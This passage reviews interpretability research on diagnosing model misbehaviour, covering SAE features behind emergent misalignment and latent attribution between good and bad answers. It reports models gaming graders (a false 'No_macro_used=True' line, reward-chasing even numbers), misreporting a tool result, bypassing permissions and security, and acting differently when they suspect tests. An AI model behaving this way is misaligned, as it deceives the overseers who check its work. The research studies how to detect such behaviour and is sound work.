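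The same paper reports tracing a second odd behaviour to training data. Its appendix describes "answer thrashing", in which Opus kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its working kept arriving at 24. The researchers already suspected that Opus had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and they used the autoencoder to check this.

### OpenAI's persona features

In OpenAI's best-known case, its researchers deliberately produced a fault to study it. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about one subject at a time. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for ways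 to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

They looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from ordinary training text.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and picked the ten that most strongly produced misbehaviour while leaving the answers mostly coherent. Steering the retrained models the opposite way reduced their misbehaviour.
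4. They read the passages on which those ten features were strongest.

The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and, in chats, to prompts that try to make a model play an unscrupulous character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. They suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters from its training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why a narrow fault spreads to other behaviour. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had weakened most and found several related to helpful assistants. Steering also linked these features to good behaviour.

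Some of this explanation was available without the SAE. When the researchers gave similar training to o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or a character called AntiGPT. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that reading such reasoning is useful but may not remain so, and that many models don't reason in writing. Steering also showed that strengthening one direction in the activations caused the misbehaviour, which the written reasoning couldn't show.

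The repair didn't need the SAE. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health answers, so retraining on the subject of the original fault seems to undo more of it.

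Wang and colleagues make a stronger case for internal access when they propose the toxic persona feature as an early warning. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, and the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% were bad. The 44-prompt test still gave a misalignment score of 0% at that proportion. Mild misbehaviour appeared on the test at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

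The result for the cheating model is more persuasive, because other tests confirmed that something was wrong. At 5% bad data, the alarm was about a model that showed no harm in the test, so it was an early warning only if the developer was about to train on more of the same data. Reading the data would also be a fair alternative. If 5% of examples are bad, a random sample of 60 contains at least one bad example with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, though subtly wrong health advice may be hard to recognise.

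The researchers list several ways their task was easier than a real audit. They already knew the fault, a language model could detect it reliably, and they could compare the faulty model with a copy from just before a short burst of narrow training, which tends to leave obvious traces. They also say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions in activations. This report is useful, but they did not present a measured comparison.

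### Comparing a good answer with a bad one

A developer may not have a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, and even if they do, the features that changed most may not be the ones that cause the fault. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tried to avoid both problems by studying a single model that misbehaves only some of the time. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable, and estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to each answer.

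Let L be the model's log-loss on an answer, which is low when the model finds that answer likely. For a feature with direction d, at word position t of the prompt,

δₜ = −(gₜ·d) × ((aₜ − ā)·d)

where aₜ holds the activations, ā is their average over many other prompts, and gₜ is the gradient of L with respect to aₜ. The value estimates how much L would rise if the feature's reading fell back to its average. If the reading is 3 above average and the gradient along d is −0.2, then δ is 0.6, so the feature made the answer more likely. The researchers average δ over the prompt and subtract the value for the acceptable answer from the value for the bad one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ:

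difference = −((g_bad − g_good)·d) × ((aₜ − ā)·d)

A feature therefore scores highly if it is unusually active in the prompt and pushes the model towards the bad answer more than towards the good one. Like the estimate used in SHIFT, the score is a linear approximation.

The first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers ranked the features using 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second, then tested the top 100 by steering. More of these features changed the behaviour than did the top 100 chosen by the older method, which compares activations between two models, and their average effect was larger.

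The same feature ranked highest for both faults. It responded to heated political writing, and steering with it made answers provocative and extreme. In models without the faults, steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Someone reading the two sets of bad answers separately might not have guessed that they had a common cause.

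Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't trace either fault to particular training examples or report a fix in a released model. They compare their method only with another that reads activations. They don't test the obvious black-box alternative, which is to give a language model the same pairs, ask what distinguishes the bad answers, and test its explanations by editing the prompts. Their method also needs answers that someone has sorted into good and bad, so it helps explain faults the developer has already noticed.

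### What a model knew or believed

Anthropic's reports often address a different kind of question: what a model was thinking when it did something wrong. Karvonen and colleagues quote recent system cards, which Anthropic publishes to describe a new model's abilities and risks. One claims that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", and another that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". The transcript may not settle such claims, because a model can misbehave without writing down its reasons.

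In one example from the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. Deception appeared in the descriptions only where Opus wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that Opus had noticed the conflict and had not planned to deceive.

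They checked the first part of this account with circuit tracing, which showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while Opus read the question and outweighed a feature for a number ending in 92 in the tool's reply. They could have tested the same account with prompts alone by giving Opus a sum too hard for it to do without the tool. If Opus repeated the tool's wrong answer, that would support the account. Neither method settles whether Opus intended to deceive, and the paper doesn't report a fix.

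The second example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are short commands that stand for longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The autoencoder's descriptions treated the line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one.

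A person reading the script could see the macro and the false statement, so the tool added only the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for causal evidence in a toy version with Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, turned the old and new descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activations at one position. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did.

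This is the kind of intervention needed to support a claim about motives, though it used a different model and a much simpler task. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't recur when the researchers used the public version of Opus. An easier experiment had already shown that the formula mattered, since Opus always gave an odd number without it.

The descriptions can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to general themes than to specific details, and to claims that recur at several neighbouring positions, because both were more accurate. But they could check accuracy only for claims about the text the model was reading, because there are no known correct answers for claims about what a model thinks. Karvonen and colleagues add that investigators often take these readings after the model has acted, when a sign of deception may reflect what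 it has just done instead of what it intended.

### Whether a model recognises a test

The best-supported claims of this kind concern evaluation awareness, meaning that a model suspects it is being tested. This matters for debugging because a model that behaves well only during tests will appear to have no problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description at any of them referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

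On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and in 7 of those evaluations Opus never mentioned a test in writing. The researchers couldn't observe what Opus believed, so they made changes that should affect that belief. Steering Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the awareness measure in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

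These checks make it likely that the tool detects something real, but the percentages still don't measure how strongly Opus believed it was in a test. In a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, Opus wrote about being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it, apparently because 50 positions were too few to cover a long response. The researchers accept that asking Opus afterwards whether the conversation had been a test might also work, but they prefer the tool because a question prompts fresh reasoning and a dishonest model could lie. These reasons are sensible, but the researchers didn't compare the two methods.

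Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports how often evaluation awareness shaped what the model did. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readouts connect evaluation awareness to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the card that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

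The 43% figure is weak because it counts causal claims, and readouts from activations did not help predict causes in the CHIVE test. cheema also objects that the card gives little idea of in which direction, or by how much, awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. To measure that, Anthropic would have to vary how much the model suspects a test and compare its behaviour.

The model's own statements partly support the rise in the score. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concluded that this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict, and that conclusion would therefore hold without the readouts.

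### The missing comparison

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with what someone found by reading only the transcript. Without one, nobody can tell how much the tool added. The researchers still consider it useful for a tool to confirm what the transcript suggests, but they recommend that future reports separate what a reader could see in the transcript from what only the tool revealed.

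*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated system that searched training transcripts for unusually strong SAE features and found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one case, a feature labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. But the feature responded to terms such as "dishonest", so a keyword search might have flagged the same passage. The system may still be useful for sorting huge numbers of transcripts, because SAEs can do this with far less computation than a language model that reads them all.

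The natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every position it describes, so covering a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. A language model that reads the same transcript processes its 10,000 tokens once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call longer transcripts impractical for the autoencoder, and the transcripts in real audits are often longer.

The same paper does compare the autoencoder with training-data search, using the planted fault from Anthropic's blind audit. The researchers gave an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools to investigate the copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits reward-model biases. Auditors with the autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of auditors that could search all the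 training data.

It gave no benefit to auditors who could search only the general text, which included the invented documents about the biases. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did worse with the complete data because they mostly looked through the later training stages, where they expected the fault to have arisen. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. This time the researchers had trained the SAE on generic text without the invented documents, and it had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for their common cause.

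The result suggests that internal access is useful when the training data is unavailable, but with some reservations. The autoencoder starts as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contain what the model learned from the invented documents. The researchers think that training the autoencoder drew this knowledge out, so the tool works partly by elicitation. They also placed it at the layer where earlier work had found a feature for the biases. Autoencoders trained on a later layer identified individual habits but not their cause, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.
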